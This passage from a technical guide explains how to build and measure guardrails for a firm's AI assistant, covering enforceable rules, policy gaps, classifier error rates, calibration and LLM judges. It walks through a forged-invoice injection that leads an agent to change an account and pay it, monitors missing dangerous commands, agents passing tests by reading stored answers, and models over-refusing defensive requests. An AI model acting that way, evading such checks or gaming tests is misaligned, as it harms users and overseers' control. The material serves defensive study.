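Software that can hold a payment until the confirmation is ready could enforce the rule. Ray's gate can't, because it has to decide on the payment when the agent proposes it.

A gate can't enforce a deadline such as "confirm within 24 hours", because it can't stop the 24th hour from passing, even though a finite history would show the violation. Ray's theorem assumes that the gate can refuse any action that would break the policy, and Ray cites earlier work by Basin and colleagues that separates the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. The firm could instead forbid a second payment to any supplier whose last payment is unconfirmed. The gate can enforce this rule exactly by refusing the second payment, though one payment per supplier could still go unconfirmed forever.

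To enforce even a safety property, the gate needs enough memory to tell an acceptable history from an unacceptable one, and correct answers to any factual questions the policy raises. Ray calls the source of these answers an oracle and assumes it is never wrong.

### The firm's three rules

**The daily cap** needs a separate running total for each recipient and day. Suppose the cap is £2,000 and the plumber has already received £1,500 today. Another £840 would bring the total to £2,340, so the gate refuses it. In Ray's version, a trusted clock dates each transfer. If the model supplied the date, it could get around the cap by writing tomorrow's date.

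Ray's model also handles actions one at a time, and the firm has to make its own system do the same. If the plumber has received £1,000 and two agents each propose £840 at the same moment, the gate may check both transfers against the £1,000 total and allow both, bringing the total to £2,680. The gate therefore has to check and update the total as one step that no other transfer can interrupt.

**Revocation** is simpler still. The gate keeps a flag that changes when the user withdraws access, and after that it refuses everything. The gate can guarantee that nothing goes out after the flag changes, but the user cares about when they clicked "revoke". If the identity service refreshes its permissions every ten minutes, the firm can promise only that nothing goes out more than ten minutes after the click, provided the refresh works. The register should contain that weaker promise.

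**The personal-data rule** is also a safety property, because an email that breaks it does so at the moment it is sent. A lookup can check whether the recipient is on the approved list. But no test can determine without error whether a message contains personal data, so the firm has to rely on a classifier that is sometimes wrong.

Whether an email contains personal data can depend on facts outside the message. An email saying that "the new hire in Leeds" is off for chemotherapy identifies someone if the Leeds office hired one person this month, but perhaps not if it hired forty. A classifier that reads only the text has to give the same verdict in both cases. Giving it the staff list would help, but someone would still have to decide how small a group must be before a description identifies a person. There is no reason to blame undecidability for these difficulties, since emails have a maximum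 length and nobody has shown that "contains personal data" is undecidable.

The firm could get an exact guarantee by narrowing the rule. Baracaldo advises using ordinary code wherever a rule is precise enough, so the firm could have code block any message to an unapproved recipient that contains a string in the format of a National Insurance number, and leave the rest to the classifier. The code would enforce that rule exactly, but it would let the chemotherapy email through. Whether the narrower rule is worth having is a policy question.

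The firm could instead block all email to unapproved recipients. This would guarantee that no personal data reached them through the gate, but it would also wrongly block many harmless emails. Amer and colleagues warn against assuming that such blocks do no harm, because people may need some of the blocked messages for their safety. If the plumber isn't on the approved list, the gate would stop the email warning him that an attacker has got into his mailbox.

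Even exact rules about single actions don't guarantee that the whole task goes well. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that runtime monitors give guarantees over one step or a short horizon, and that no current system reliably extends safety from single actions to whole tasks at scale. Even if the cap works exactly as the firm wrote it, the assistant might pay the first of two instalments and then hit the cap on the second, so that the plumber stops work with the boiler in pieces.

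The firm can now write down what it may claim for each layer. Every row also depends on the relevant actions or messages reaching the layer.

| Layer | Guarantee | Conditions | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily cap | No recipient gets more than the cap in a day | Trusted clock; complete ledger; one entry per supplier; check and update in one step | That the money goes to the right person |
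| Revocation rule | Nothing goes out once the gate has the revocation | The flag comes from outside the model and stays set | How soon after the user's click the gate gets it |
| Code check for National Insurance numbers | No message in which the code finds that format goes to an unapproved recipient | Correct recipient list; the code reads the whole message, including attachments | That the message contains no other personal data |
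| Personal-data classifier | None, only a measured error rate | Test messages resemble real ones | That any particular message is free of personal data |
| Judge | None, only a measured error rate | It receives the account on file with every transfer | That any particular transfer is legitimate |
| Jailbreak check | None, only a measured error rate | It finishes before the model can act | That it will recognise an attack with new wording |

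## Checking the policy for gaps and overbroad rules

A layer that enforces its policy exactly also enforces any mistakes in it. If someone types the daily cap as £20,000 when the firm meant £2,000, the gate will allow ten times the intended amount and still pass every test against the written rule. A classifier that follows the policy more closely can even let through more harmful messages, because a less accurate one sometimes blocks those that no rule covers.

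In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail that applies a written "safety constitution", explains its reasoning and then gives a verdict. They scored it on whether the reasoning applies the constitution correctly and whether the verdict follows from the reasoning. A guardrail could get full marks on both and still let through the firm's unreleased price list if the constitution doesn't cover price lists. Wang and colleagues say that they don't assume their constitution is exhaustive, and that incomplete or ambiguous policies may still cause failures.

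The firm's policy doesn't define personal data. Suppose the firm now defines it as anyone else's name, home address, phone number, date of birth or account number. The email about "the new hire in Leeds" contains none of these. Letting that email through used to be a miss by the classifier, but is now a policy gap because the policy allows the email. The classifier's measured miss rate will fall, although the same email still goes out.

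### Five faults to look for

| Fault | Example from the assistant |
|---|---|
| Unnamed hazard | No rule mentions the price list |
| Unprotected field | The personal-data rule checks the "To" line of an email but not the "Bcc" line |
| Harmful sequence of allowed actions | The assistant changes a supplier's account number on file, then pays the new account |
| Stale fact | The list of approved recipients includes accountants the firm stopped using in June |
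| Overbroad rule | A permission covers a whole accountancy practice, or a prohibition stops a fraud warning |

Hazard analysis is the main way to find unnamed hazards, but a hazard can be in the risk register and still be missing from the policy. For example, only the judge's prompt deals with transfers to accounts that suppliers don't control, so someone shortening that prompt could remove the requirement without noticing. The firm should add a fourth rule prohibiting transfers to any account that the supplier doesn't control.

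A fact in the policy can be out of date even when the service that supplies it works correctly. For example, the recipient directory may return the list of approved recipients exactly as the firm wrote it, even though the list is now wrong. An expiry date on each entry would force someone to review it.

### Unprotected fields and other authoring errors

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a gate that checks each field of a tool call separately. A call can have the right format even if an attacker supplied one of its values. For example, a coding agent might read a log that contains the word "approved" and copy it into the field that records whether someone has approved the change. The agent is allowed to quote the log as evidence, but not to use it to fill that field.

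In 192 test cases, a format check alone stopped none of the unauthorised actions, while the field-by-field gate stopped them all. Santos-Grueiro wrote these cases to separate the two approaches, so they show how the failure works but not how common it is.

His policies must classify every field, and the gate rejects any call that contains an unclassified one. This is a good default for the firm to copy. If the policy author forgets the "Bcc" field, the gate will block legitimate emails, which staff will complain about, rather than allow a leak that nobody notices. The default doesn't help if the author classifies "Bcc" as harmless.

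Santos-Grueiro also audited his own policies, which covered 149 fields across 24 endpoints where a call has an outside effect. The audit recorded 18 findings, 9 of them high-severity. They included approvals written in ordinary language and permissions that didn't specify a destination. By the end, no finding blocked use of the policies he had evaluated, but he says independently written policies still need review. A firm writing its first policy will probably find problems too.

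His appendix on residual risks lists five practical errors. Here they are with examples from the firm's assistant:

| Error | Example | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|
| A field has no protection | The rule ignores "Bcc" | Policy |
| A permission to use outside text is too broad | An invoice may supply the payment reference, but the permission also lets it supply the account number | Policy |
| Copied text gains authority later | The assistant copies an invoice note into the ledger, and a bookkeeping agent follows it as an instruction | Policy |
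| A check overlooks what the receiving software will do | The policy treats an attachment as a document, but the bank's software runs it as a batch of payments | Policy |
| A helper program bypasses the gate | An old payment tool connects directly to the bank | Integration |

Rewriting the policy can fix only the first four.

### Harmful sequences of allowed actions

Microsoft (2026) released its Agent Governance Toolkit as open-source software in April 2026. In May, Microsoft warned in its list of limitations that the toolkit does not connect individually allowed actions that together do harm. The customer list posted to Slack is one example. In another, which is harder to detect, an agent finds a confidential HR document through a permitted search tool and summarises it in a permitted Slack message. The toolkit doesn't track which documents influenced the message, and the summary may not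 share a single phrase with the original.

The same page suggests some partial remedies. One is to limit the number of tool calls, but this leak takes only two, so a limit low enough to prevent it would also prevent most useful work. Another is to search outgoing text for confidential patterns, but the search can miss a paraphrase. Restricting the domains an agent can send data to would help stop an email to a competitor, but not a post to a public channel in a service the firm already uses.

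In *Governance at the Speed of Agents*, Siddique (2026) describes two further controls in the toolkit he created. With the first, an agent declares its planned actions, a person or the system approves the plan, and the toolkit compares each action with it. Depending on the setting, an unplanned action may still go ahead and trigger an alert. The second control sets a joint limit for several agents. For example, three agents making 40, 35 and 30 calls together exceed a limit of 100, although none does so alone.

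A declared plan helps only if the approver recognises the danger. Suppose the firm lets the assistant update supplier records. After reading the forged invoice, the assistant plans to replace the plumber's account number and then pay him £840. The plan looks like ordinary bookkeeping. When the judge later compares the payment with the account on file, the two match because the assistant has changed the file.

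Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, which followed in June, lets a rule take earlier tool calls into account. The firm could use it to block payments to any account the assistant put on file until someone has phoned the supplier. However, each check runs separately, so a rule can use earlier calls only if the software running the agent supplies them. The firm has an integration fault if the design requires that history and the software omits it, and a policy fault if no rule uses the history.

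In September 2026, Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a consultancy's assessment, still identified the sequence problem as a risk, but it relies on Microsoft's own list and doesn't report a new test. A firm that uses the toolkit should check the limitations of its installed version and try a harmful sequence itself.

### Reviewing the policy with cases

People who know what the firm can safely disclose often can't read policy code. Rubinlake notes that changing a policy in Microsoft's toolkit means editing configuration files, running tests and deploying the result, so legal and compliance staff depend on engineers. A table of concrete cases lets them take part in the review:

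1. The policy's author lists every action the assistant can take, the data it can use, the possible destinations, and the facts that can change the answer, such as today's payments or whether a document has been released.
2. For each boundary in the policy, the author writes one case just inside it and one just outside.
3. Someone else labels each case twice, without seeing the author's labels. The first label records what the text allows, and the second what the firm should allow.
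4. The reviewers repeat this for sequences of actions.
5. They record each disagreement, the decision and who made it.

Here are some of the second reader's labels:

| Action and data | Destination | State | By the text | Should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer of £500 | Plumber | £1,500 already paid today | Allowed | Allowed |
| Transfer of £500.01 | Plumber | £1,500 already paid today | Forbidden | Forbidden |
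| Email with the price list | A customer | Day after release | Allowed | Allowed |
| Email with the price list | A customer | Day before release | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Email: "our customer with the bakery opposite the station is three months behind" | A supplier | Supplier not approved | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Email with a courier's phone number | A visitor waiting for the parcel | Visitor not approved | Forbidden | Allowed |

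Labeling each case by both what the text allows and what it should allow separates problems that a single label would mix up. If the text allows a case it should forbid, the policy has a gap or an overbroad permission. If the text forbids a case it should allow, the policy has an overbroad prohibition. If the author and the second reader disagree about what the text allows, the text is ambiguous.

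Suppose the two readers disagree about the text in 9 of 60 cases, mostly over what counts as an account number. No classifier can agree with both readers on those nine, so the firm should rewrite the definition before it measures a classifier. Agreement on the other 51 doesn't prove the policy is right. Two people from finance could both forget the price list, so it would be better if the second reader came from sales.

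Sequences soon become too numerous to test by hand. If the assistant has 12 actions, there are 144 ordered pairs and 1,728 sequences of three. The reviewers can start with pairs where the first action changes a fact that the second action's rule relies on, such as the supplier's account number. They can then test pairs where the first action reads data that the second can send. These two groups include the forged-invoice sequence and both of Microsoft's Slack examples.

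### What automated analysis can prove

A table might cover 60 cases, but software can sometimes check a property for every possible request. This works best with policy languages that limit what a rule can express, such as Cedar, which Amazon developed and released as open source. Cedar's rules are simple enough to translate into logical formulas, so it avoids the problem of undecidable policies.

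Let *P*(*r*) mean that the policy allows request *r*, and let *F*(*r*) mean that the firm has said *r* must never happen. A program called a solver searches for a request that satisfies both:

*P*(*r*) and *F*(*r*)

If the solver finds a forbidden request that the policy allows, the firm has a concrete example of the gap. If it proves that no such request exists, the policy blocks every forbidden request the formulas can describe. Microsoft warns that a typo in a policy file can silently disable every rule that denies an action. Checking the file against a list of forbidden requests in this way would reveal the problem before anyone used the file.

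The solver can also compare an old version of a policy, *P*₁, with a new one, *P*₂. Only the new version allows requests that satisfy "*P*₂ and not *P*₁", and only the old version allows requests that satisfy "*P*₁ and not *P*₂". When a firm tightens a rule, the second comparison can reveal legitimate work that the new rule would stop.

None of this can show that *F* describes what the firm wants. Suppose the firm proves that no message labelled "personal data" can go to an unapproved recipient. The email about the bakery has no such label, because the firm's definition doesn't cover it, so the proof is valid and the email still goes out. If the same person writes the rule and the property from the same mistaken definition, the two will match and the check won't reveal the mistake. The proof also relies on correct labels, as the calendar agent's rules do.

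The proof is still useful because it eliminates one source of error. But someone other than the rule's author should write the property, preferably from the reviewed cases rather than from the rule.

### Harm from blocking too much

To close the gap that the bakery email revealed, the firm replaces its list of identifiers with a broader rule that unapproved recipients may not receive anything they could use to work out who a person is. This rule forbids both the bakery email and the chemotherapy email.

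Then an attacker breaks into the plumber's mailbox. The assistant drafts a warning to the managing agent of the building next door, who uses the same plumber: "Someone has broken into your plumber's email. Please phone him before paying any invoice with new bank details." The old rule would have allowed this message because it contains no listed identifier, but the new rule forbids it because the managing agent knows who the plumber is. The managing agent never gets the warning and pays the attacker £2,000.

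Amer and colleagues warn against treating blocks like this as harmless. They add that the people affected may never learn what the policy withheld. The blocked message might even have shown that the policy was faulty, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that the policy works. Their examples are illustrations, not findings about any real filter, and they don't claim that unrestricted release would be safe.

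There is also a good case for cautious blocking, because the firm can't recall a sent email but can usually review a blocked one and send it an hour later. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the GTG-1002 attack, which Anthropic reported in 2025, as evidence that failures in refusal policies can cause real harm. It also notes that refusal mechanisms can block harmless defensive work while letting through malicious requests that hide their purpose. A stricter rule may therefore seriously hinder legitimate users without stopping a careful attacker.

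The disagreement is easier to judge with some arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability that a message is harmful, *H* the loss from sending a harmful one, and *W* the loss from withholding a legitimate one. Blocking has the lower expected loss when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently *p* > *W* / (*H* + *W*)

Suppose a leak costs £5,000 and delaying an ordinary email costs £50. The firm should then block any message with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. Withholding the fraud warning costs £2,000, so the threshold for that message rises to about 29%. If the firm assumes that withholding a message does no harm, *W* is zero and any risk justifies a block. Blocking on a small risk makes sense for most of the firm's email, but not for an urgent warning that nobody will review in time.

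The cybersecurity framework similarly accounts for both sides. It rates a request on two measures of possible harm, its technical complexity, its benefit to defenders, and how often legitimate users are likely to make such a request. The last factor matters a lot for the firm, because a rule that seems reasonable for one email can be a heavy burden if staff need to send a thousand like it every month.

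Language models do refuse legitimate security work in practice. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tested models on 2,390 real examples from a US student competition in defending computer networks. The models refused defensive requests containing security-sensitive keywords 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral wording. Telling the models that the user was authorized to do the task increased refusals.

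These figures cover refusals by the models themselves, not by external guardrails, and we can't work out from a ratio what share of all requests the models refused. The study's summary also doesn't quantify the harm from the refusals. But a fraud warning naturally contains phrases such as "broken into" and "new bank details", so a language-model judge could make the same mistake. Adding "the firm has authorised this" to the email would be a poor fix, since an attacker could write the same words. Approval, like the user's identity, should reach the gate from a source the model can't write to.

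### Revising the rule

Amer and colleagues point out that several messages may meet the same need, so a policy doesn't have to allow all of them. The firm could keep the warning email blocked if someone phones the managing agent instead. It chooses to escalate fraud warnings to the head of finance, who can release them or phone the agent himself. He needs to see the whole message and have time to read it, or he will soon approve warnings out of habit.

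The firm also makes an exception that lets staff identify a person to someone who is already dealing with that person on the same matter. Without this exception, the assistant couldn't tell a courier that the receptionist will sign for a parcel.

To compare the versions, suppose that the original policy, with its list of identifiers, fails to forbid 60 of the month's 500 harmful actions. Of these:

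- 20 are transfers to the wrong recipient
- 22 are messages that identify someone without a listed identifier
- 10 disclose confidential business information, such as the price list
- 8 are harmful only as part of a sequence

The second version adds the fourth rule on transfers, a fifth that protects confidential business information, and the broader definition of personal data. The third keeps all of these and adds the two exceptions. These invented counts assume that every guardrail enforces the text perfectly:

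| Version | Harmful actions the policy allows (limit 25) | Legitimate actions it forbids (limit 995) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List of identifiers | 60 | 100 |
| 2. Anything that identifies a person, plus two new rules | 8 | 1,400 |
| 3. Version 2 with the two exceptions | 10 | 200 |

The first version exceeds the firm's limit on harmful actions even if the classifiers make no mistakes, and the second exceeds the limit on false blocks. The third meets both limits, although its exceptions let through two harmful messages that the second would have stopped. If the firm adopts the third version, the policy forbids 490 of the 500 harmful actions. To stay within the limits, classifiers, dispatch and failed dependencies can together let through at most 15 of those 490 and wrongly stop at most 795 additional legitimate actions.

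## Measuring classifier errors

With the policy settled, the rest of the system can let through at most 3.1% of violations (15 of 490) and wrongly stop at most 0.8% of the legitimate actions that the policy permits (795 of 99,300). The firm therefore needs two figures for its classifiers:

- miss rate = violations let through ÷ all violations
- false-block rate = legitimate actions stopped ÷ all legitimate actions

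A single accuracy figure would hide both kinds of error. A classifier that allowed everything would judge 99.5% of the assistant's actions correctly but miss every violation.

### Thresholds and the trade-off curve

Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a score leads to a block. The judges in Ray's experiments rate each action from 0 (clearly safe) to 100 (clearly unsafe), and the gate blocks anything at or above the threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations and also stops more legitimate work. Here are three invented settings for the firm's classifiers, taken together:

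| Block at or above | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 10.5% | 2% |
| 20 | 3% | 15% |

None of these thresholds meets both limits. Plotting the two rates for every possible threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold only moves the firm along this curve.

Vendors often report only the area under the curve, which is the probability that a random violation scores higher than a random legitimate action. Ray ran 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, and got areas from 0.66 to 0.86. Three judges with areas of about 0.81 had visibly different curves at low false-block rates, the range the firm cares about. The firm should therefore ask a vendor for the miss rate at a false-block rate of 0.8%.

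### The limit on any rule

For any miss rate the firm will tolerate, the available information sets a minimum false-block rate. Ray derives this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 theorem in statistics. For each thing the gate might see, the best rule divides its probability among violations by its probability among legitimate actions. It blocks the cases with the highest ratios first and continues until the miss rate is low enough. If a rule blocks a low-ratio case and allows a high-ratio one, swapping the two would catch more violations for the same number of false blocks.

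No other rule, ensemble or wrapper that uses the same information can beat the resulting curve. The firm's current judge may fall far short of the best curve for the text it reads, so a better model could still help. But no model can determine from the email alone whether "the new hire in Leeds" is one person or one of forty.

Extra information can improve the best possible curve and can't make it worse, though a particular judge may fail to use it. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction came from the user in one case and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge given only the call would score 50% at picking out the unauthorised one. Given the instruction's source as well, a judge with 7 billion parameters scored 96.7%, one with 3 billion scored 56.1%, and one with half a billion stayed at 50%.

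*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two harmful commands that Anthropic's automatic approver for coding agents let through. In one, the user asked the agent to run a deployment tool, which also overwrote the project's source code. In the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The wording of the requests did not reveal this damage. Adding a short report of what each command did in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, gave the approver enough evidence to block both. The report had a median size of 0.9 KB, and the sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command.

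In practice, blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, but Ray's curve is calculated as if it didn't. Ray reran an agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes with the 3-billion-parameter judge at its gate. Successful attacks fell from 4.7% of episodes to 0.4%, but the gate blocked 78% of proposed calls, and the agent completed 18.0% of its tasks, down from 25.4%. In a second run with 389 matched pairs of episodes, five attacks succeeded only when the gate was on, because a block had led the agent to take different actions. The firm therefore has to test the assistant with the gate running as well as score stored examples.

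### Published error rates

Ray also tested Llama Guard 3, a content-safety classifier that Meta released in 2024. On a small curated set of tool calls, it caught 85% of violations with 9% false blocks. On AgentDojo, it caught only 54% of the injected instructions, with 10% false blocks. Ray attributes the drop to the classifier's categories, which describe harmful content and only partly apply to breaches of an agent's policy. For example, a request to send £840 to a new account can breach that policy without containing anything offensive.

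A mismatch can also cause false blocks. In *Parallax* (2026), a gate at its strictest setting blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. A classifier trained on the text of prompt injections caused 14 of these blocks by labelling ordinary emails and file operations as injections with a confidence of 1.00.

Llama Guard 3 is an old model now, and vendors have since published error rates for classifiers that check an agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes the system that replaces permission prompts in its coding agent. A fast filter checks each action that fixed rules haven't already allowed, and a slower stage rechecks any action the filter flags. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds a test with 1,053 planted dangerous commands. The blog post *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) reports the catch rates OpenAI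 measured for Auto-review, a similar feature in its Codex agent. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent stress test of auto mode.

| System and source | Violations tested | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, fast filter only (Anthropic, March) | 52 real cases of the agent exceeding its instructions | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Auto mode, both stages (Anthropic, March) | The same 52 | 17% | 0.4% |
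| Auto mode (Anthropic, August) | 1,053 planted commands | 11% | Not given |
| Codex Auto-review (OpenAI) | Synthetic cases of the agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Auto mode, stress test (besthub.dev) | 142 violations among 253 actions | 81% | 19.8% |

The first two rows show a trade-off. The slower stage removes most of the false blocks but lets through more than twice as many violations. In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's history.

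The gap between 17% and 81% has several possible causes. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without sending them to the classifier, while the stress test counted every action. That explains only part of the gap, because the miss rate was still 70.3% on the 160 actions that went to the classifier. The stress test also used constructed scenarios, and another Claude model labelled the actions, with human checks. The firm cannot infer from either figure how such a classifier would handle invoices.

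OpenAI's 0.9% is the share of requests that Auto-review refused although a user had approved them, so it is an accurate error rate only if those approvals were correct. Anthropic reports that its users approve 97% of permission prompts, many of them apparently by reflex.

### Base rates and the reviewer's day

At the middle threshold, the firm's classifiers have a 10.5% miss rate and a 2% false-block rate. To keep the sum simple, treat all 500 harmful actions as violations and all 99,500 others as permitted:

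| | Violations | Legitimate actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 448 | 1,990 | 2,438 |
| Allowed | 52 | 97,510 | 97,562 |

Only 448 of the 2,438 blocks (18%) are correct. Legitimate actions outnumber violations by 199 to 1, so the classifier blocks far more legitimate actions than violations even though both of its error rates look respectable. If violations were ten times rarer, about 2% of blocks would be correct at the same error rates.

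Suppose a person reviews every blocked action. Over 21 working days, they would review 116 a day, about 95 of them legitimate. At two minutes each, this takes nearly four hours a day. The reviewer soon learns that "release" is usually the right answer. If they release one in ten of the real violations out of habit, another 45 harmful actions go through, almost as many as the classifiers missed.

Anthropic's August study suggests how often human reviewers can miss a harmful item. Its 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission prompt contained a clearly dangerous command. They rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, and the testers weren't protecting their own projects. They had also seen almost nothing but safe prompts, whereas nearly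 one in five items in the firm's queue is harmful, which may keep its reviewer more alert. Even so, the firm shouldn't assume that its reviewer catches every harmful item.

Making false blocks less disruptive can reduce the load. Auto mode returns a blocked action to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another route. A person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This suits the firm's emails less well, since an assistant that rewrites a blocked message may find wording that the classifier doesn't detect.

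The firm could also raise the threshold. If auto mode's rates with both stages were to carry over to the firm's traffic, there would be 398 false blocks a month, well inside the limit, and 85 misses. About half of all blocks would be correct. With the fast filter alone, misses would fall to 33 and false blocks would rise to about 8,460. Both settings would miss more than the 15 violations the firm can tolerate.

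### What a clean test can support

Suppose the firm tests a classifier on 300 violations and it catches every one. If the true miss rate is *m* and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰, which is 0.049 for *m* = 1%. A classifier with a miss rate of 1% or more would therefore pass the test less than 5% of the time, so the firm can report 1% as a 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate. As a rule of thumb, the bound after *n* cases without a miss is 3/*n*. A single miss in the 300 cases raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

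The bound applies only to violations sampled in the same way as those in the test. If 250 of the 300 emails contain a National Insurance number, the result is almost no evidence of whether the classifier would catch the chemotherapy email. If the 300 emails are rewordings of ten originals, the test is closer to one with ten cases than to one with 300.

The same calculation applies to false blocks. At its default setting, the gate in *Parallax* blocked none of the 50 legitimate actions, a reported rate of 0%, but the 95% upper bound is 5.8%. At that rate, the firm would see about 5,800 false blocks a month. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) reports no false blocks in 10,000 cases, with an upper bound of 0.038%, but warns that this result covers only the kind of content the gate was tuned for.

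Anthropic's 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic says the set is small because each case needs an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice and label it.

The firm has the same difficulty. It set a limit of 1 missed wrong transfer in 20, a miss rate of 5%, and would need 59 wrong transfers with no misses to support that. It would collect only about 20 a month, even if somebody found them all. It will probably have to write test cases as well, and should report results on real and written cases separately.

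### Conformal calibration

The firm can also start from the miss rate it wants and work back to a threshold. A method called conformal calibration does this without assuming anything about the shape of the scores:

1. Collect *n* violations and have the classifier score each one.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For a target miss rate *δ*, calculate *k* = (*n* + 1) × *δ* and round down.
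4. Use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold. If *k* is 0, block everything.

If the next violation comes from the same source as the *n* examples, it is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places when ranked among them. The gate misses it only if it takes one of the lowest *k* places, which has probability *k*/(*n* + 1), at most *δ*.

For a target of 1%, *k* reaches 1 only when *n* + 1 is at least 100, so the firm needs at least 99 violations. With 98, following the method means blocking every action, which meets the target but leaves the assistant unable to do anything.

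The conformal guarantee needs only 99 examples, while the clean test needed 300, because the guarantee holds on average over all the sets of examples the firm might have collected. With 99 examples, about one set in twenty would produce a threshold with a true miss rate of 3% or more. The clean test supports the stronger claim that the miss rate for this particular classifier and threshold is below 1%, with 95% confidence.

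A gate can overblock even when it has enough examples. With 99 examples, the threshold is the score of the lowest-scoring violation. If that violation is the chemotherapy email, with a score of 2 out of 100, the gate will block everything that scores 2 or more. With 999 examples, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score, so one strange email no longer determines it.

In Ray's experiments, each calibration used half of AgentDojo's 35 violations. That was too few for a target miss rate of 5%, so all 23 judges ended up blocking everything. At a 10% target, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate instructions. Setting a target for a whole task requires even more data. If a task has 20 actions and the firm wants at most a 1% chance of any miss, the simplest version of the method needs a target of 0.05% per action, which requires 1,999 violations.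 The guarantee also no longer holds once attackers choose their wording to suit the classifier, because their messages no longer resemble the calibration examples.

### Violations visible only in the system's state

An email containing a price list can be harmful just before the list is released and harmless just after, even if the text is identical. If a test set contains only isolated messages, its labels can't distinguish the two.

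To build *LatentRiskBench*, Cong, He and colleagues (2026) scripted compliant office workflows, then edited the earlier steps so that the same final action broke the policy, for example because an approval was missing. The core of the test has 100 such violations, each paired with a compliant version, and 24 violations that are easier to see.

They measure residual risk as the share of risky workflows in which a violation remains after the safeguard has acted. A score of 0 means that the safeguard removed every violation, and 1 means that it removed none. This is narrower than the definition in Guide 51, since it leaves out how often risky workflows occur and how much harm they do. The results differ greatly by type of violation:

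| Safeguard | Visible in a single step | Revealed by the final action | Visible only in the system's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Rules for single steps | 0.13 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Rules for the whole history | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Language-model judge | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| GuardAgent | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

The breakdown is more useful than the paper's overall scores. GuardAgent's overall score is 0.20, which can't be a plain average if 100 of the 124 cases are the hardest type.

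The fourth row shows that access to the history wasn't enough. Cong and colleagues had more success with an auditor, also a language model, that first works out the relevant facts from the history and the system's records, such as who has approved what, where the data is going and how sensitive it is. The auditor flagged 96 of the 100 hidden violations and wrongly flagged 6% of the compliant twins. A check of the final action alone flagged 9 of the violations. These cases are deliberately difficult, but the firm can tolerate false blocks on only 0.8% of its ordinary traffic.

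The same auditor produced the residual-risk scores, so its mistakes affect them. Its verdicts agreed closely with human labels, at 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Over four weeks, Cong and colleagues also audited a marketing agent used by an online retailer. The agent did well by the usual measures, completing 92% of its tasks, with violations in the outcomes of only 8%, but its measured residual risk was 0.61. They counted actions that would break the policy if they went ahead, such as sending a draft containing internal prices to an outside marketing platform, and confirmed each one by replaying it in a sandbox. The firm could easily have the same problem with its price list. The remedy is to give the gate the release date and the history of changes to supplier accounts.

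### Faults in the judge that does the measuring

Firms often use a language model to grade test results, because people are slow and expensive. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes eleven ways this went wrong in systems where one model rewrote prompts and another graded the results. In one case, the judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1 because it would run out of memory under load. In another, a faulty import program marked non-compliant contracts as compliant, so the judge counted correct warnings as errors, and the model that rewrote prompts deleted the rules that had produced those warnings.

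Wahi added fixed checks that could overrule the judge. Over about fifty rounds of changes, they recorded 13 rejections or reversals:

- six changes that lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%
- three that told the model under test to read files or run commands
- two that added too many examples to the prompt
- one that replaced the scoring instructions with a placeholder
- one run that passed an impossible test case, because the agent had found the stored answers

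The judge approved all six changes in the first group. The placeholder is a doubtful entry, because Wahi says elsewhere that the automatic selection accepted that change and only a human audit caught it. The scoring software replaced each unreadable reply with a middling score, which happened to improve the average. The firm should always count an unreadable verdict as an error instead of assigning it a score.

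A test case that no honest analysis could pass is easy to add and worth copying, because it can help reveal when agents have access to the answers. Agents that could read stored answers scored 100% on a set of 47 contracts that included one such case. Without that access, the same agent setup scored 68.1%.

Some failures had no fixed remedy. One judge rated a stray semicolon as more serious than an illegal three-year contract term. Another failed a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. Wahi offers only a partial remedy for lenient scoring, and its effect has not been measured. Four rounds of rewriting the judge's instructions did not improve agreement with the reference scores. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. These results come from one family of models and mostly small test sets, and another model supplied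 39 of the 54 sets of reference scores.

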